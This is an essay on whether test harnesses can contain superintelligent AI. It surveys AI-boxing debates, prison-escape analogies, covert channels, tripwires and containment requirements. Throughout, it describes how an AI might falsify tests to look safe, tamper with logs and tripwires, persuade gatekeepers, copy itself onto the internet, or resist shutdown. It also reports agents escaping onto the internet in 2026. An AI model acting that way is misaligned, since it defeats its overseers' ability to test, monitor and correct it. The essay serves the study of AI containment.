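# Can a test harness contain a superintelligent AI?

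## What the dispute is about

A test harness is the software and hardware in which a developer runs and observes a program before release, with no connection to anything the program could damage. Programmers use them every day. For example, a programmer writing code to take payments for a shop will first run it offline against an imitation bank that accepts made-up card numbers and returns prearranged answers. If the program charges a customer twice, nobody loses money. The programmer reads the log, corrects the mistake and reruns the tests, then releases the program when it passes.

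The practice depends on a rarely stated assumption that the program has no tendency to interfere with its own test. A payment program, for example, does not behave better when someone is watching. The assumption is less secure for artificial intelligence. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental tasks about as well as a person, and warns that once such a system matches or exceeds human intelligence, "testing itself may not be safe". Many goals a developer might give it would, as a side effect, give it reasons to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet, or persuade the people around it to do something dangerous.

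The dispute is about whether a harness could contain a system more capable than the people who built it, and whether it would have to if the system never communicated with them. People have argued about this since the early 1990s, often without noticing that they were answering different questions.

### The terms

A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, define it in much the same way. Nobody worried about how to contain Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because although it was superhuman at chess, it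 could do nothing else.

*Containment* means limiting a system's effects on the world by restricting its surroundings, without changing its goals. Other writers call it "boxing" or "confinement", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides control methods into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape what it aims at (shown as a table in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*). Boxing belongs to the first group, along with rewards that humans control, deliberately poor hardware or data, and tripwires that shut the system down when it becomes too dangerous.

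An *operator* is a person who runs the system, reads its output or gives it input. A *gatekeeper* is whoever has the power to release the system or pass on its output. The same person may be both, but a laboratory could have a dozen operators, none of whom can release anything.

A *channel* is any route by which the system can affect something outside the harness. A network cable is a channel, and so is a printed test score, because somebody uses the score to decide whether to release or scrap the system. A harness with no channels would be perfectly secure, but its owners could not learn anything about the system by testing it.

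The word "harness" has recently gained a second meaning, which can mislead readers who come to the older arguments from current engineering. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an "agent harness" as the software that lets a language model act by processing inputs, managing the model's calls to tools and returning the results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the term the same way. An agent harness extends a model's reach, which is close to the opposite of containing it. Both companies also use "evaluation harness" or "eval harness" for software that runs a model through set tasks and records how it does. This is nearer to the sense used here, though Anthropic's definition covers instructions, tools, recording and grading and does not mention isolation.

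### Holding a system and measuring it

A test harness has two jobs. It has to contain the system, so that nothing the system does during the test causes harm outside, and it has to measure the system accurately. For a payment program, one offline machine does both jobs, so there is no reason to separate them.

A test harness can contain a model and still grade it wrongly, even in harmless cases. Anthropic describes a customer-service test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome, but the test graded this as a failure because the people who wrote the task had not foreseen that solution. A harness can also record a program's behavior well without containing it. For example, a developer who tests a program on a machine with an open internet connection may get an excellent record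 of what it did but not prevent the damage.

The gap becomes serious when a system has some reason to influence its own test result. Babcock and colleagues argue that air-gapping a computer, which means physically disconnecting it from every network, does not protect the integrity of the tests, the monitoring software, or the hardware, which the system could alter in ways that outlast the test. They think an unsafe AGI would probably try to falsify the tests so that researchers believe it is safe. If it succeeded, the researchers would release it even though the containment had never failed.

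Barriers inside the harness, between the system and the instruments that monitor it, help with both containment and measurement. They keep the system in and prevent it from tampering with the readings. But more detailed measurement also makes containment harder, because operators learn about the system through a channel, and more detail requires a wider one.

### Three claims

People who say that a superintelligence can safely be kept in a harness may mean any of these:

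1. A harness can hold it for the length of a test.
2. A harness can hold it for good, while people use what it produces.
3. Nobody has to hold it, provided that nobody converses with it.

Many people accept one of them and reject the others. Babcock and colleagues want containment for testing and say it is not a long-term solution. They see it as a tool for developing systems that are safe for other reasons, such as having learned what humans value or not resisting when their makers correct them. A system with both properties would need no container. Experience with software suggests that developers will not build such a system on the first attempt, and the harness is meant to contain the failed attempts.

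Permanent containment is a much more ambitious idea. The engineer Eric Drexler was its early advocate. By Vinge's account, he held that rules or physical confinement would let people examine a superhuman machine's results and use them safely. The main objection appears in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is an operator called Alice who carries out a contained system's plans. If the plans are worth having, she will be helping to build things that no human could build alone, and taking many steps that she does not understand. The system will then be acting on the world through her. On this argument, a system that cannot affect the world is "safe but useless", and it stops being safe as soon as people use it.

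This is a strong argument against permanent containment but a much weaker one against a test. A developer runs a test to evaluate the system, not to get a new medicine or machine from it, so a system that is useless as a product may still be well suited to testing. The test result is still a channel through which the system can affect the outside world, but that channel can be narrow, and nobody has to build anything the system designed.

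The claim about conversation, that a system can be contained if it has no one to talk to, is separate from both. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an encyclopedia entry by Bloom and Multicore on a forum for AI safety researchers, lists two challenges, which are keeping the system from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing someone to let it out. Preventing conversation addresses the second but does not obviously address the first. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy named three dangers in 2016, and only persuasion requires a listener. A system could tamper with the test or copy itself onto the internet without one. The claim is therefore too strong, although a system with no one to talk to may well be much easier to contain.

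People misapply evidence when they confuse the claims. The AI-box experiment, for example, is a role-playing game in which one person acts as a contained AI and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. The game may or may not be good evidence about gatekeepers who talk with an AI, but it provides little evidence about a test in which nobody talks to the system.

### Two opposite charges of fallacy

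Each side in the dispute accuses the other of a mistake in reasoning, and the two accusations are nearly mirror images.

Pessimists argue that a weaker party cannot cage a stronger one. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, a year in the house takes about half a minute outside, and a test that lasts one day for the operators gives the system more than 2,700 years to think. Keeping the test short is therefore little protection by itself. But the advice has no effect until one of the masters reads it and acts on it, at the masters' own pace, so the story is a better argument against taking a contained system's advice than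 against testing one.

The story illustrates a more general point that security engineers call Schneier's Law. Babcock and colleagues word it as "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break." A builder who looks hard for a way out and finds none has learned about the limits of their own ingenuity. People who argue for containment are judging a harness by the escapes they can think of, but a superintelligent AI can think of others.

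The opposite charge is that greater intelligence does not imply that an AI cannot be contained. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, which discusses their report for the American think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out that a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. One of their examples is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a secret, truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. For every possible message of that length, some key would have produced the same coded text, and all the keys are equally likely. Someone who intercepts the text therefore learns nothing from it about the message except its length, however intelligent they are.

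A forum post, *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?*, makes the same point using chess. The builders of a harness set up the board, so they can leave a vastly stronger opponent with a lone king against a king and three rooks, a position that no amount of skill can win. The post is responding to pessimists, who compare containment to a game that the weaker player is bound to lose.

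Each charge is right that the inference it attacks needs a further premise. We can conclude that a system smarter than us will get out only if we also assume that a way out exists and that the system can find and use it in the time available. Likewise, failing to see a way out shows that there is none only if the search covered everything. For the one-time pad, a proof rules out every way to recover the message from the coded text alone, but it does not protect the place where the key is stored or the people who know it. A whole harness includes processors, an operating system and staff, so it is not much like a cipher and even less like a chess position, where every legal move is known. Its builders assembled it from parts that other people made, and they do not have a complete list of what a system inside it could do.

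Writers also use "contain" to mean different things. Alfonseca and colleagues argue from the theory of computation that *total* containment is impossible in principle. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, argues that this still leaves room for practical work on safety. Vermeer and Heitzenrater themselves allow that perfect containment may never exist. They hope for safeguards that slow a hostile system down, make each step harder and raise the chance that someone notices. A person can think total containment is impossible and still think a harness is good enough for a week of tests, in which case the dispute is about how much protection is enough.

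### A short history

The pessimists were more persuasive early on. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in 1993, replying directly to Drexler, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, suggests that Yudkowsky's later AI-box games may have helped persuade the young AI safety community that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end and that it should work on the system's goals instead. Programmers objected in online forums in 2009 and 2010 that testing in isolation was everyday engineering and that nobody uses people as a test harness. Their opponents replied that the harness would have to let out enough information to judge the system but nothing that could do harm, which sounded hard.

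The philosopher David Chalmers gave the discussion a name, the "leakproof singularity", in a talk in October 2009. "Leakproof" means that no information gets out of the containment. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of the talk, describes the method as creating the AI in a simulated world, giving it no exit and no outside input, and going slowly. Academic papers followed from 2010 on, including *Thinking Inside the Box* and *Leakproofing the Singularity* (both 2012), from which Bloom and Multicore draw their list of containment strategies. Although the kind of machine to be contained did not yet exist, Babcock and colleagues then tried to make the subject a branch of computer security, with threat models and levels of containment.

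The question has come back because testing capable models is now routine. Anthropic's guide describes agents that work over many turns, use tools and change their environment, and it advises developers to test them from the start of development and continue after launch. According to the guide, language models went from solving 40% of one widely used set of programming problems to solving more than 80% in a single year. The guide's tests measure whether an agent does its job well. Whether the same equipment could also hold a system trying to escape is a separate engineering question, and people who believe it could are relying on more than an analogy with chess.

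## The case that a test harness can hold a smarter system

Tim Tyler, who writes essays about machine intelligence, made the programmers' case most fully in the comments of *Open Thread, August 2010* (2010), a general discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter, WrongBot, had written that the word for testing an AI of unknown friendliness is "suicide". Tyler replied that people restrain intelligent agents all the time, in prisons, and usually succeed. Together with similar forum comments from 2009 and 2010, the argument makes six claims:

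- Prisons hold people who may be smarter than their guards and who often outnumber them.
- Many weaker agents can restrain one stronger agent.
- A cage does not have to be intelligent.
- A society that can build the system can also build a box to test it in.
- The guards can be machines.
- People can have a great deal of safety if they are willing to pay for it.

Tyler added that engineers can often test a large system in pieces or at a small scale first. The argument rests on experience, so its strength depends on how closely that experience resembles containing a superintelligence. Prisons are the best-documented part of that experience.

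### The prison record

In any given year, prisons hold nearly all their inmates. Culp (2005), in *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States*, combined national surveys from 1988 to 1998 and estimated that about 1.4% of the prison population escaped each year. About 3% of inmates escaped at some point during their term.

Most of the escapees had little security to get past. In Culp's data, 88.5% of escapes were from minimum-security facilities, where an inmate can often walk away. A survey described in Prison Legal News' *Prison Population Up, Escapes Down* found a little over 15,000 escapes across 1989 and 1990, of which only 755, about one in twenty, were from medium or maximum security. *Escapes from Federal Custody* reports the same pattern in Canada's federal prisons in more recent years.

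The lowest figure comes from Slate's *How Often Do Prisoners Escape* (2001), which reports that a single federal prisoner escaped in four years, out of a population of more than 115,000. If the population was about that size throughout, that is one escape for every 460,000 prisoner-years, compared with about one for every 70 at Culp's national rate. Better security can hardly explain a gap that wide, so the two sources probably count different things. The broadcaster GPB reports that the United States has no national data on escapes and no agreed definition of one. Some institutions record an escape as attempted if they catch the prisoner within minutes, and some count walkaways separately. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Escape Offenses* lists 253 escape cases among 66,662 federal cases in fiscal year 2025, but it counts people sentenced for escaping, so it does not give an escape rate.

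Whatever the exact rates, the difference between security levels supports Tyler's case. Prisoners escape mostly from places where governments choose to use light security, and rarely from those where governments pay for walls and surveillance.

The figures are much weaker evidence that a prison can hold someone cleverer than its guards. None of these sources sorts prisoners by intelligence, and few escapees seem to have needed much of it. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Jeff Mellow*, a profile of a criminologist at John Jay College, summarizes a study of 503 escape incidents in 2009. Many of the escapes were opportunistic, and even the planned ones were often not very complex. A prison's record with opportunists is little guide to how well it would hold an inmate who studied the building constantly and understood it better than its architect.

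A prison can also be useful even if some inmates escape. At Culp's rate, a wing of fifty inmates has only an even chance of getting through a year without an escape. The public tolerates this partly because the police catch most escapees, more than 92% of them in a study by Mellow and his co-authors. Unlike a fugitive, a program might be in many places at once. Tyler describes a version of this problem in *Stopping Superintelligence*, where he notes that a machine may build other machines or subcontract its work, so an operator who switches it off could still face "an army of its minions and hired help". A harness therefore has to rely mainly on preventing escape, whereas a prison can also rely on a manhunt afterward.

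### The first prison

WrongBot granted that prisons usually hold agents of human intelligence, but asked how effective the *first* prison was, "because that's the equivalent case." The reply points to two advantages that modern prisons have and a harness for a superintelligence would lack.

Guards and prisoners belong to the same species, so an architect who designs a prison knows roughly what every inmate will be able to do. Nobody can jump a twenty-foot wall, and even the cleverest prisoner has only two hands and needs to sleep. The range of human ability is narrow enough for one design to hold everybody, with some margin. No comparable list of limits exists for a superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, asks people to imagine "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind five-year-olds", as quoted in Slashdot's *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity*. The children would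 build a wall that other children could not climb, without realizing that an adult could step over it.

The other advantage is practice. Prisons have improved through centuries of escapes, each of which exposed a weakness while doing no more harm than society could bear. The improvement is visible even over short periods. In 1984, American prisons reported 7,903 escapes, or 1.93% of inmates. The rate then fell continually, according to Prison Legal News' *Prison Escapes and Killings Down*, and by 1991 the number was down to 5,793, even though the prison population had grown by more than 76,000 in that year alone. *Inmate Escape Incidents, 1992-1996* (Lyons, 1997) reports that five inmates escaped from New York State's prisons in 1996, the fewest in twenty years. The decline seems to have continued in the past two decades, and an expert interviewed for LEX 18's *How common are prison escapes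 in the US* credits perimeter detectors, motion detection and security cameras.

Tyler answered that a harness for a superintelligence "won't be the first prison - or anything like it". This is partly right, since programmers have been isolating untrusted software for decades. Another commenter, rwallace, added that real technology develops in small steps with constant repairs, and that people would arrive at intelligent machines through this same process of repair. If so, developers could improve harnesses as people improved prisons, by learning from each failure. JGWeissman replied that with a superintelligence there would be no later repairs. Developers could easily write the correction, but they would have to apply it to a powerful system that did not want it.

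The disagreement is about how much more capable each new system is than the one before it, and whether the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from. So far, rwallace has been right that progress would come in small steps, since developers have released AI models in a long series of versions. But the comment also predicted progress "decade by painfully slow decade", and language models have improved much faster than that. Harness builders get to practice, but they have months between rounds instead of the generations prison builders had, and they have practiced only on systems weaker than the next one.

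### Weaker guards and simple cages

Whether many weaker agents can restrain a stronger one depends on the kind of strength. Fifty people can hold a door shut against a weightlifter because their pushes add up, but ideas add up less reliably. If seeing the flaw in a lock takes an insight that none of the fifty is capable of, the group may be no better off than a single guard.

Organizing guards into layers can make them more effective. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a commenter called Byzantine Laser suggests several layers of checks, with people who have little or no contact with the AI controlling the computing equipment and its outside links. The AI would then have to get past all of these people instead of one. This protects well against a careless or dishonest guard, but it does little against an equipment flaw that they have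 all missed.

A cage with no intelligence, such as a steel door, stops only what its builders anticipated, but it does not get tired and nobody can talk it into opening. If it is simple enough, people can also inspect all of it. A cut cable or a concrete wall may be nearly that simple, but most of a harness is far more complicated. A commenter in *Open Thread, August 2010* wrote that engineers could not yet say that a system built to a given blueprint would grant its users certain listed abilities "and no other", and gave this as the reason security breaches are routine.

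The same difficulty affects the claim that a society able to build the system can also build a box that holds it. Making a thing and controlling it are often separate inventions, though the claim sounds convincing because both seem to call for the same intelligence. Chemists first made nitroglycerin in the 1840s, but it wasn't reasonably safe to carry until Alfred Nobel invented dynamite twenty years later.

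Tyler thought that this kind of worry amounted to betting that the builders would be incompetent, when they would probably be very smart people with very smart machines to help them. His example was the first manned moon rocket, which had many safety features and worked the first time. WrongBot replied that the rocket was not trying to deceive anyone. The rocket's history also counts against the example, because the Saturn V flew twice without a crew before it carried anybody, and two of its engines shut down early on the second flight. The crewed flight succeeded because the engineers had already been able to fail with nobody on board. This is a good argument for testing, but it leaves open whether people could recover as easily from a failed first test of a superintelligence.

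### Guard machines

Tyler mainly answered the comparison with the first prison by arguing that if we have a powerful intelligence to test, "then we can have powerful guards too." Defenders of the harness also argued that jailers have society's force behind them, and that better technology helps jailers and jailed equally, so the balance between them should stay about the same. A skeptic objected that the smarter boxes "have to come from somewhere", and that assuming someone will supply them later is a poor plan.

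In prisons, technology has favored the guards because the prison decides who gets it, but in a test harness the developer's most capable technology is the system being held. The developer has no good reason to trust that system as a guard until it has passed its tests. That leaves three kinds of guard. An older AI system has a longer record but is less capable than the system it would be guarding. A second copy of the new system would be equally capable but would share any dangerous goals the new system has. A simple monitoring program is easy to check but catches only what its programmers specified.

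An older AI system might be good enough to guard a smarter one. It does not have to match the smarter system at everything, because the operators can give it advantages. They can pause the smarter system to give the guard more time, run a hundred copies of the guard, and let it inspect the smarter system's internal workings while keeping its own hidden. The guard also only has to raise the alarm once. A team of ordinary auditors has similar advantages when it examines the books of a brilliant fraudster.

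These advantages are less valuable if the guard cannot understand what it reads. Tyler suggested that developers could scan a machine's "brain" and see what it was thinking. A commenter called soreff, whose department wrote software for designing electronics, doubted it. The department already struggled to add enough diagnostics to show when a program was going wrong without overwhelming its programmers with output. Soreff argued that a lie might appear in an AI only as the aim of putting an observer's beliefs into a certain state, perhaps one of 10,000 aims at the time. Nobody could recognize it as a lie without noticing that those beliefs did not match the facts. Tyler conceded that this was an engineering problem "with difficulties and constraints", but expected designers to make their machines easy to inspect, because they would need to debug them.

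Simpler guard programs were already in use in 2010. The thread quotes an account of high-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells shares faster than any person could. According to this account, many of the firms' programmers spent most of their time trying to keep the software from running out of control. They surrounded it with gatekeeper programs, which they had to keep rewriting in a hurry as new trading algorithms came out. This supports Tyler because machines were guarding machines, but the programmers were always catching up with the firm's newest software.

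A developer could try to solve the problem of trust step by step. People would first check a system weak enough for them to understand, then use it to guard a slightly stronger one, which would guard the next after passing its tests. Every step would have to succeed. If each step independently had a 99% chance of success, the chance that twenty steps would all succeed would be about 82%. In practice the steps would affect one another, because a guard that wrongly passed a dangerous system would make that system the next guard.

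### How much safety a developer would have to buy

Tyler wrote that safety is usually an economic trade-off and that people can have a lot of it if they pay. The difference between minimum-security and maximum-security prisons supports this, at least for dangers that the buyer understands. Extra money will pay for a higher wall and a longer search for unknown flaws, but the buyer cannot tell how many flaws remain.

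People may also be unwilling to accept the burdens of containment, and Tyler was ambivalent about this. In the thread, Tyler expected customers to demand stop buttons, so that dangerous projects would struggle to raise money. In the essay, Tyler is more pessimistic, expecting a project that insists on getting a machine's values right to lose the race to less careful ones. Tyler also warns that people will be reluctant to switch superintelligent machines off for inspection because they are so useful. Even the remedies Tyler recommends there "would not remove all risk", and some of them are not containment. For example, a machine that pursues a goal will normally resist being turned off, since it can achieve nothing more afterward. Tyler proposes designing its goals so that being off always counts for exactly as much as carrying on, which would reduce a developer's need for the harness if it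 worked reliably.

A harness used for many test runs must be very reliable on each one. Suppose that it has a 0.999 probability of holding the system on any one run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it holds for all of 1,000 runs is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so it will probably fail at least once. If the probability for each run is 0.99999, the chance that it holds for all 1,000 rises to about 99%.

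| Chance of holding on one run | Holds on all of 100 runs | Holds on all of 1,000 runs | Holds on all of 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Automated testing can easily reach 10,000 runs, so a developer would want a harness at least as reliable as the one in the bottom row, and preferably more so. That reliability is hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that a harness fails less than once in 100,000 runs, a developer would need to see about 300,000 runs in a row without a failure. Those runs would also have to involve a system as capable as the one in question, so the developer would have to take the risk in order to measure it.

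The calculation assumes that runs fail independently, which is reasonable for accidents such as a technician plugging in the wrong cable. The assumption is wrong for design flaws, because every run uses the same harness. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the harness contains a flaw the system is certain to find on every run. The probability of holding on a single run is again 0.999, but the probability of holding for all 1,000 runs is also 0.999, because the harness fails on every run if it has the flaw and on none if it doesn't.

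If the main risk is a shared flaw, a long series of tests is thus less dangerous than the table suggests. However, shared flaws also weaken two common ways of making a harness safer. The first is to put several barriers one behind another. If three barriers each fail one time in a hundred and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. If they all run on the same type of chip, or their designers made the same mistaken assumption, they may fail together close to one time in a hundred.

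Engineers also rely on a harness's clean record, but a flaw may be so subtle that only a system above a certain level of ability can find it. Every earlier system would have missed it, perhaps over millions of runs, and the first system above that level might find it every time. The harness's failure rate would then jump from almost zero to almost 100% between one version of the AI and the next, with no warning in the data.

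Prisons are better protected against a shared flaw because they differ from one another. In the 1990 survey that Prison Legal News describes, 7.7% of Oregon's prisoners escaped while Missouri reported no escapes, so whatever was wrong in Oregon did not lead to any reported escapes in Missouri. A developer can get some of that variety by having separate teams build the barriers from different parts, which makes a mistake in one barrier less likely to recur in the next.

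## What a sealed test environment must guarantee

A sealed test environment must control what information gets out as well as keep the program inside, because a program can do damage without leaving by passing information to someone or something outside. Computer scientists worked on this problem long before there was any AI that needed containing, and people who design containers for AI have borrowed their definitions.

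### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, such as a company that feeds its payroll to a stranger's tax program. Engineers in 1973 already knew how to stop such a program from reading files the company had not given it. That left two ways for the program to hurt the company. It could do the taxes badly, or it could secretly pass the payroll to its owner. If the taxes are wrong, the company can point to the wrong figures and demand its money back, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

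A program is *confined* if it cannot transmit information to any program except the one that called it. Lampson wanted a method that would confine any program, including one whose author was trying to defeat it. The method did not have to keep a misbehaving program working. If the program got stuck, the customer would be unable to use it, but none of the customer's data would leak.

A program would be confined if it kept no memory from one run to the next and never called another program. Lampson thought this rule "quite impractical", because nearly every program depends on the operating system, which serves other programs at the same time. A more workable rule lets a confined program call programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its developers have to find and close every route by which information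 could pass through it.

Some of these routes are storage, meaning anything the program can write and an outsider can read. Others are legitimate channels, meaning outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill for its services. Lampson gave the name *covert channels* to routes that nobody intended for passing information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Later writers widened the term to include storage.

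To close the legitimate and covert channels completely, the customer must fix in advance everything that an outsider could observe through them, and the operating system must make the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down. This can take substantial resources, and it works only for channels someone has noticed. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He therefore proposed a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

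Engineers measure that capacity in bits per second. One bit answers a yes-or-no question, and ten bits pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. Noise lowers a channel's capacity but seldom to zero, since information theory shows that a noisy channel can still carry messages reliably at a low enough rate. American military guidance on secure computers from the 1980s classed 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and accepted less than one bit per second in most settings. At one bit per second, a leak carries 86,400 bits in a day, or about 1,800 words of plain text. A company might tolerate that if its secret is a database with millions of records, but a 128-bit cryptographic key would leak in full in just over two minutes.

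Lampson's leaking program has an owner waiting for the data, but an AI under test may have nobody waiting, and a signal that nobody receives does no harm. A developer therefore has to worry most about receivers that the tests create, such as a copy of the system in the next experiment, a later run on the same machine, or an employee who reads the output. The amount of information leaked is also a poorer guide to the damage than in Lampson's case. A limit on the rate keeps a large secret from leaving quickly, but a single-bit test result, pass or fail, can be enough to get a dangerous system released.

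Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012) applied Lampson's problem to AI. According to 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues, the paper classifies levels of communication by how much information they share, and proposes "safe questions" and a protocol for keeping hidden messages out of the answers. In a strict version, the system answers only a few yes-or-no questions, and the harness shuffles the answers before anyone sees them. Twenty answers in a fixed order could form any of 1,048,576 patterns, and shuffling prevents the system from choosing which one the reader sees. The scheme protects only the channel its designers chose, so the rest of the harness must block all others.

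### What the developer loses if a requirement fails

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy ask what a container needs for researchers to run tests safely and believe the results. They start from an ideal in which the system behaves like a mathematical function, always returning the same output for the same input and changing nothing else. They list six requirements, each of which prevents a real program on a real computer from departing from that ideal in some way.

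A container should have no inputs or outputs that the developer did not plan. This covers internet access, but also less obvious channels such as stray signals from the hardware and the remains of deleted files. If there is an unplanned output, the developer no longer knows what the system can affect. Through an unplanned input, the system may learn something the developer assumed it did not know, for instance that it is in a test, and then the test no longer measures what the developer intended.

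The logs must also be trustworthy. When a programmer inspects the system, the display should show the computation that actually took place, and the system should have no control over the display. Without trustworthy logs, a developer may not notice other failures, because a falsified log of an escape can look just like a log of normal operation.

The system should not be able to remove its tripwires or examine them in detail. The 2017 guidelines distinguish two kinds of tripwire. *Semantic* tripwires check the content of the system's plans for signs of trouble, such as an intention to deceive its developers. *Technical* tripwires check only how the program runs, for example whether it has modified itself. Babcock and colleagues thought it too early to design semantic tripwires for AGI, because most of the algorithms an AGI would use did not yet exist. Designers also cannot rely on a universal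 check, because no program can correctly judge the safety of every other program, as has been proved.

If the tripwires fail, the developer learns about a problem only from the logs, when it may be too late to stop it. Frequent false alarms can be almost as bad. A tripwire that stops 1% of harmless runs will interrupt 100 out of 10,000, and the guidelines warn that developers who see many false alarms may ignore or disable the tripwire.

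Test runs must be reproducible so that a developer can correct what a test finds. The developer should be able to attach extra instruments, rerun the system on the same inputs and see the same behavior, with any randomness coming from a recorded starting number. Suppose a system does something alarming at random in one run out of 10,000. If the developer makes a change that has no effect, there is still about a 37% chance that the next 10,000 runs will show no problem. A developer who can replay the original run exactly can find out what caused the behavior.

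After a test, the developer must be able to restore the hardware to a clean state, including the low-level software inside its components. Otherwise, something from one system may survive to influence the next, and deleting a dangerous model may not get rid of it. Tests that run at the same time must also be isolated from one another. Developers often treat agreement among separate runs as evidence, but ten runs that can communicate may provide little more evidence than one.

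These guarantees are easier to provide if the machine runs only the code the developer intended. A developer who cannot tell what code is running may release a different program from the one they tested. Babcock and colleagues do not include this condition in their list of six, but suggest it for future work. They propose a tool that would inspect a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, and report any code not on an approved list. Their example is a system that learns to play *Super Mario* for the highest possible score. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own instructions inside the game and set the score to the largest number it can store, 2³¹ − 1. A system built only to maximize the score would not distinguish using these bugs from playing fairly, and it would have no reason to stay inside the game if flaws in the surrounding software offered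 a still higher score.

### The tools that existed

According to Babcock and colleagues, no software available in 2016 met all six requirements. They believed engineers could meet them by combining existing tools with a few new parts. In their two papers, they assess the main tools as follows.

| Tool | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Removes most connections to the outside | Does not protect the logs, the monitors or the hardware; staff may add connections to get around technical problems |
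| Memory-safe programming languages | Prevent many common bugs that could let a program run unintended code | Programs usually depend on other software written in less safe languages |
| Operating-system sandbox | Limits a program to the files and resources on a list | People were still finding flaws in the leading products |
| Virtual machine | Separates programs that share hardware, limits network use and blocks low-level access | Same problem with flaws; poor protection for the graphics processors that AI depends on |
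| Instruction-level emulation | Already used to analyze malicious software | Makes programs run much more slowly |

The tools helped most with channels, reset and isolation, and less with trustworthy observation. Common debuggers, for example, were not built for programs that might be malicious, and could give misleading information about them.

Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandbox and virtualization product they looked at had critical vulnerabilities discovered in the previous two years, at a rate that suggested many more would follow. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that humans are able to find, but they saw no reason to expect the result to withstand something smarter. They proposed combining dissimilar barriers and adding detectors that would raise the alarm after an inner barrier failed but before an outer one did.

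Babcock and colleagues also sorted measures by how much they burden the developer. *Light* containment, such as a firewall or a virtual machine, takes about as much effort as adding a software library. *Medium* containment, such as preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, slows the work noticeably but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. *Heavy* containment includes the shuffled yes-or-no answers, a data center in a very inaccessible place, and running the system in encrypted form throughout. They doubted that light measures would hold a superintelligence, and they expected developers in a race to reject heavy ones because anyone who used them would fall behind. Competing developers may therefore refuse to use a harness strong enough for a superintelligence unless all of them are required to.

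The guidelines propose containment only as a support for testing, and one of their own observations shows that it is awkward even in that role. Researchers control everything that a contained system learns from, so they can keep it away from psychology books and personal details about the staff. But a system meant to learn what humans value has to study humans, and much of what it would need to know could also help it manipulate them. The guidelines suggest that researchers might find enough safe information to develop a value-learning method, and otherwise recommend stronger barriers of other kinds.

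In 2016, Babcock and colleagues thought such a system could be many decades away, which would give security experts time to review and repair a container. They have had less time than that. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that Anthropic had a model with the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026, and that AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in May. Those agents were not superintelligent, and whatever isolation they had was inadequate to contain them.

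### Safeguards that rest on limits

In their work for RAND, the source of the one-time pad example, Vermeer and Heitzenrater instead look for things that no attacker could do, however intelligent. They ask whether engineers could base safeguards on those limits.

Some of these limits come from computational complexity, which describes how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. For some problems, it grows so fast that a modest increase in size makes them impractical to solve. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Other limits are physical. Software with no robot arm cannot plug in a cable, and no signal travels faster than light.

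The secrecy of a one-time pad is proven, but the figure of ten trillion years assumes that the attacker can do no better than guess, and a superintelligence might find a shortcut in the cipher. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues more broadly that treating complexity as a general limit on AI overlooks extra computing resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Particular ciphers may still hold. But a designer cannot rely on the fact that many problems are hard, and so needs a specific hard problem that the attacker must solve.

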